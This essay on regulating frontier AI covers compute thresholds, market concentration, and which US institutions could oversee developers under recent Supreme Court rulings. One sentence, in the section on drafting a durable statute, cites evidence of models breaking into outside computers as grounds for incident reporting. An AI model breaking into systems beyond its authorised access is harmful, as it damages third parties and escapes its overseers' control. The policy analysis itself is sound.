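Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which affects both the debate over monopoly and the laws that use that number. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many took considerably fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted McCandlish's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

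Such a run might cost about $140 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. This rough estimate assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours.

This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, because it suggests that many leading models cost far less than $1 billion to train. But Kaplan also credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in ability, and a follower can't use methods it doesn't know about. Epoch AI researchers based the eight-month estimate on models from 2012 to 2023, when developers published much more of their research. If the leaders now keep their best methods secret, costs may fall more slowly for followers than for leaders.

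The disclosure is more awkward for legislators, because it undercuts the compute thresholds in California and New York. California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but that does not help if Anthropic's totals already include it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such thresholds would stop working once developers found other ways to improve their models. Caputo expected the main cause to be diminishing returns from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published show that pretraining has kept improving. The warning was still right, because developers now need less compute to reach the same level of performance.

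Lowering the threshold would capture the missing models, but also many others. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Anthropic's figures mean that raising it could exempt the models the law was written for.

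A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter even if it misses some frontier models and includes some models that are not at the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to find models that deserve a closer look, then testing what they can do to decide on precautions. A threshold based on company spending, or a power like the European Commission's to designate a model directly, could cover the models that the filter misses.

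Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another measure in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss is more informative about a model than the size of its training run, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on it would therefore miss much of what makes recent models capable.

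### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Narechania's argument and Goldstein and Salib's reply make different predictions, and a few years of good data could largely decide between them.

| What to measure | Result that favours Narechania | Result that favours Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an open-weight model matches a new frontier model | The lag grows well beyond a year | The lag stays near six months or shrinks |
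| Training and research costs as a share of revenue | They rise until only one or two developers can cover them | They stay low enough to support several developers |
| Price of completing the same task | It stays high while the cost of compute falls | It falls along with the cost of compute |
| Effect of using AI for AI research | The leader pulls further ahead | Followers speed up too, and the lead keeps changing hands |

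The second measurement is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and has published a snapshot of its own figures. Comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and xAI would show whether fixed costs are growing faster than the market. For the first measurement, a regulator would also need to know about unreleased models, in confidence if necessary.

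### Why the findings would need renewing

Natural monopolies can end, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on these findings. Railways dominated long-distance freight until lorries appeared in the 1920s, and mobile phones later gave callers an alternative to the local telephone wire. According to an economics textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote, regulation often fails to disappear when the monopoly does.

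Falling costs can also change which policies work. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, mathematically modelled a market in which two firms adapt one AI developer's model and sell competing products. Policies that sharpened price competition between the two firms helped consumers only when the cost of compute or of preparing data was high. When costs were low, the lower prices left the firms with too little reason to improve their products, and subsidies for compute worked better. This is a simplified market with a single developer, but it shows how a policy that helps consumers could stop helping them as costs fall.

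A law justified by concentration should therefore require periodic new findings for each layer, and its duties should lapse if the findings no longer support them. The period between findings could differ by layer. A finding that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips might hold for five years, because competitors need years to build factories and learn to run them. A finding about frontier models could be badly out of date after two years, because a rival might by then match the model that prompted the finding at an eighth of its original cost.

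## Who could regulate, and would the rules survive in court?

Even a government that has measured the AI market correctly needs a law that lets it act on the result. The FCC's rules on internet access show why. The agency banned broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites in 2010, 2015 and 2024. The argument for the bans was a fairly ordinary one about bottlenecks, since the company that owns the wire into a house controls what reaches it. None of the three bans is still in force, mainly because of a long dispute over whether Congress had given the FCC the power to impose them.

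### How broadband kept changing category

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 puts common-carrier duties on telecommunications services but not on information services. In 2002 the FCC decided that internet access over cable was an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* (2005) without deciding whether it was the best reading of the Act. The Court applied the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently.

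The same deference later allowed the FCC to make the opposite choice. After losing in court in 2010 and 2014, the agency reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the change. A new Republican majority reversed it in December 2017, and the same court largely upheld the reversal. In April 2024 a Democratic majority restored the 2015 classification. All three votes were 3–2 along party lines, and Congress had not changed the definitions.

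The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* two months later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, applied this approach and set aside the 2024 broadband rules. It reasoned that a broadband company lets customers retrieve information stored elsewhere, and the Act lists retrieval among the features of an information service.

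An agency's new reading of an old statute is therefore a weak basis for a major programme. The fairness doctrine was largely the FCC's own creation, so the FCC could drop it. Must-carry, by contrast, is still law because Congress wrote it into a statute in 1992. *Loper Bright* should make reversals like those over broadband rarer, but it also makes it harder for an agency to stretch a law from 1934 or 1996 to cover a technology its drafters had never seen.

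States gained room to regulate broadband when the FCC gave up its own power over it in 2018. The agency also tried to stop states from passing net neutrality laws. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, explains that this failed because an agency can override state rules only where it has authority to regulate, and a federal policy of leaving an industry alone does not give it that authority. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the law survived an industry challenge.

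### Where would an AI model fit?

A chatbot is not a telecommunications service, because it answers the user's question instead of passing it on unchanged. It looks much more like an information service, which the 1996 Act defines as a way to generate, store, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications".

Public Knowledge argues that even this category may no longer fit, because if broadband is itself an information service, a chatbot delivered over broadband is not delivered "via telecommunications".

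This argument probably goes too far. The Act defines telecommunications, which is the transmission of signals, separately from a telecommunications *service*, which is the business of selling that transmission. Broadband companies still transmit signals even if they no longer count as selling transmission, so a chatbot's answers may travel by telecommunications. An open-weight model running on a laptop with no internet connection more clearly fits neither category.

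The FCC gains little from either answer, because the Act gives it hardly any direct power over information services. Its "ancillary" authority lets it regulate something closely connected to a job Congress has given it, and it has used this authority to override state rules on internet telephone calls. But in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), an appeals court held that ancillary authority does not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. The FCC had tried to require televisions to include copy protection that would act on programmes after they arrived. A model generates its answer before anyone transmits it, so a rule about how a developer trains or tests the model would face the same objection.

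### The FCC's questions about state AI laws

In September 2025, the FCC nevertheless asked, in an inquiry about obstacles to laying cables, whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit companies from providing wired telecommunications services. It was relying on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state and local rules that have that effect. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had described the section as protecting "modern infrastructure", but Public Knowledge points out that Congress wrote "telecommunications service".

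The best argument for jurisdiction starts with network operators. Suppose a state banned automated systems from rerouting telephone calls around a broken cable. A carrier that relied on AI for this might struggle to provide reliable service. Under an FCC interpretation that the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2020, a rule can violate Section 253 if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete, even if the company can still provide service. Industry trade groups supported the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

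That argument could defeat a badly drafted state law about telephone networks, but it would not apply to California's SB 53, which does not stop anyone from running a network. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) acknowledges that Section 253 also exempts competitively neutral state rules that are necessary to protect public safety or consumers. Even if the section applied, a state could argue that its AI safety law qualifies for this exemption.

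Twenty-three attorneys general, including California's and Colorado's, objected in December 2025 to the FCC's inquiry into preempting state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) sets out their main argument, that the FCC cannot override state law on information services it has no power to regulate. The attorneys general listed state laws on subjects such as AI-assisted rent setting and consumer scams, and said none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. They also objected on procedural grounds that the inquiry did not define AI, name a state law or identify an actual barrier, so nobody could tell what the agency might do, PYMNTS reported.

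In June 2026 the FCC proposed rules based on the inquiry. Its main proposals would give local governments 120 days to decide on permits and limit the fees they charge. They do not include a rule on state AI laws, and *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) does not mention AI. The agency is still considering whether to act against particular state requirements, but the proposal gives little sign that it will act against AI laws next.

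### What Executive Order 14365 can and cannot do

In Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, President Trump gave the FCC a second assignment: to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC was to start within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which the order also required. Carr later said the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

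The order does not itself override any state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that a president can use an order to direct federal officials but generally cannot override state laws with one. Congress can, and so can an agency acting within powers Congress gave it. A leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name, but the final order singled out only Colorado's AI Act. Developers must keep obeying a state law until a court blocks it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

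Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026, deadline for publishing the list. According to a commentary from WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, the department had still not published it by June 22, leaving the FCC "in limbo". No disclosure standard appears to have followed by late November.

The Justice Department moved faster, creating a task force in January to sue states over AI laws and joining xAI's suit against Colorado's AI act in April. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the legal arguments, though WLF counts this as the task force's first victory.

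Those arguments may be weak against safety laws. The order suggests that some state AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside California. Bullock reads the decision as generally protecting state laws that don't discriminate against out-of-state businesses. SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they are based in California.

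The threat of losing federal money may influence states more. The order directed the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband grants from states on its list, and Bullock cites an estimate that these grants could total more than $21 billion. California can afford to lose its share more easily than a small rural state can. A state legislature might therefore drop a lawful bill rather than risk its grants.

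### Which institution should do the job?

| | Legal basis today | Main weakness | Exposure to political change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FCC** | Communications Act, mainly for networks and broadcasting | AI models are not telecommunications services | A new majority can reverse its policies |
| **FTC** | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | No clear power to require safety tests | The president can remove commissioners at will |
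| **New expert agency** | None until Congress passes a law | Needs votes, money and scarce technical staff | The president would control its leaders, but only Congress could repeal its duties |
| **States** | General power to protect residents | Congress can override them, and their rules may conflict | Independent of the White House, but exposed to funding threats and their own legislatures |

Of the existing federal agencies, the FTC is the best placed to oversee frontier developers. If a developer promises to test its models and does not, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. SB 53 makes this power more useful because it requires large developers to publish such promises. But the FTC cannot easily impose a testing duty on a company that has promised nothing, and it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Its authority also excludes common carrier activities,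 so if Congress classified frontier developers as carriers under the Communications Act, the FTC would lose power over that part of their business.

So far the FTC has mainly considered using its deception power against state laws. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that Executive Order 14365 called for. The theory is that users expect the most accurate answer a model can give, so a developer deceives them if it changes the answers to satisfy a state without telling them, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

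This theory does not cover a developer that tells its users about the changes, because that developer is no longer deceiving them and could obey both the state law and the federal one. It also does not cover the testing duty, since running a test does not alter a model's answers. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

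Both agencies would also have to satisfy the major-questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Sixth Circuit relied on this doctrine when it paused the net neutrality rules in August 2024, though it later rejected them based on the statutory definitions. Ropes & Gray expects states to use the doctrine against the FTC, because Congress never clearly said that a ban on deceptive practices could cancel state AI laws. Developers could also use it against a future FTC that tried to turn the same ban into a licensing system for models.

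Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would rather have Congress create a new agency. They compare the use of old laws on new industries to hasty software patches that pile up until nobody can safely change the code. Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. That breadth would suit a field in which one company may run the cloud, train the model and own the app store.

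Their best evidence is what happened without such an agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government had enough leverage to stop a model, but it gave the public no settled rule for when it would do so again.

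Some technology executives prefer an industry body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar laws and supervision, an AI version would have much less authority over a developer that refused to cooperate.

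A new agency would take time to build, and the states already have laws in force. Many in Congress want to limit those laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum instead, so that states could keep stricter rules. Someone would then have to decide which state rules count as stricter. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal minimum but cover fewer developers.

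*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on December 1. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA warned that conflicting state rules could drive small companies out of some states. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would restrict the states for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers has a good point about definitions and reporting forms, which Congress could standardize without much loss. Fiefia's point is stronger for new hazards, since a state can often legislate while Congress is still negotiating.

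### Can a regulator be independent?

Congress long tried to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in 1935. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. A useful AI regulator would probably need to do all three.

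The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, based on its distinct history, which an AI commission founded in 2027 would lack. Congress could still usefully slow the commission's important decisions, for instance by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If a five-member commission needed four votes to block a model, the president's party could not do it alone unless it held four seats. The same rule might leave the commission unable to act in an emergency, so it would make sense to require four votes for a long ban but let a smaller group order a suspension of a few days.

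In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's system of fines. The FCC had fined AT&T $57 million for mishandling customers' location data, and AT&T argued that it had a right to a jury. Two years earlier, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court had stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties in its own hearings. The Court allowed the FCC's fines because an FCC order alone does not bind anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department must sue and prove the whole case to a jury.

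Congress could copy this system for AI, but the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that it makes the agency depend on the Justice Department, which may have other priorities. A developer on good terms with the White House might ignore a fine and wait out the five-year deadline for a suit. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits, though after *Slaughter* the president could still dismiss its leaders. It would be safer to let state attorneys general enforce the federal law as well, as they already can with the federal law on children's online privacy. *Jarkesy* should be less of an obstacle to an order suspending a dangerous model than to a fine, because courts have traditionally issued such orders without a jury.

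### Writing a statute that lasts

Congress should put the main duties in the statute and give a named agency express power to fill in the details. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, for example, would bind developers even if the agency had too few commissioners to vote. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can let an agency define a term, so a frontier law could require the agency to update the definition of a covered developer, using spending, training compute and measured abilities. That would help with the compute thresholds that Anthropic's December disclosure has called into question. An explicit grant of power would also be a good defense against a major-questions challenge.

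Congress would need to limit the power it gives a regulator. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service because Congress had given the FCC adequate guidance. A private company helps run the fund, and the Court accepted this because the FCC makes the final decisions. The use of private AI auditors would be easier to defend in court under the same arrangement. They could test a model and recommend a suspension, but a public official would decide whether to order one.

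*Turner* showed that findings can matter a great deal when a rule may burden speech. Congress should record separate findings for each duty, because the duties rest on different facts. Evidence of models breaking into outside computers supports incident reporting. An access rule needs evidence that a company controls something rivals cannot replace and has a reason to withhold it. With separate findings, a court could reject the access rule if the market later became competitive, without casting doubt on the reporting rule.

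The law should also make the duties separable, so that if a court strikes one down, the others can survive. The Communications Act has had a clause to this effect since 1934. It helped in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), when the Supreme Court found that an exception to the federal ban on robocalls violated the First Amendment, but removed only the exception and kept the ban. In a frontier law, the duty most vulnerable in court is probably one to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. Congress should put it in a different section from the duty to run tests, and make clear that testing must continue even if a court strikes down the publication duty.

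The clause that overrides state law needs similar care. If Congress replaces state reporting rules with a federal one, and a court strikes down the federal rule but leaves the override in place, developers will not have to report to anyone. Congress can prevent this by blocking state rules only while the matching federal duty is in force.

Scheduled reviews can keep a law accurate, but they can also lead to long litigation or allow the law to lapse. The 1996 Act required the FCC to review its limits on media ownership regularly, and the resulting lawsuits lasted 17 years, until the Supreme Court ended them in 2021. If a duty expires unless Congress renews it, a deadlocked Congress will let it lapse.

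The access duty should expire unless Congress renews it, because a bottleneck may disappear and the government should have to prove that it still exists. The testing duty should continue until Congress repeals it, because a missed renewal deadline would not make a model safe. The agency should update the tests in the meantime.
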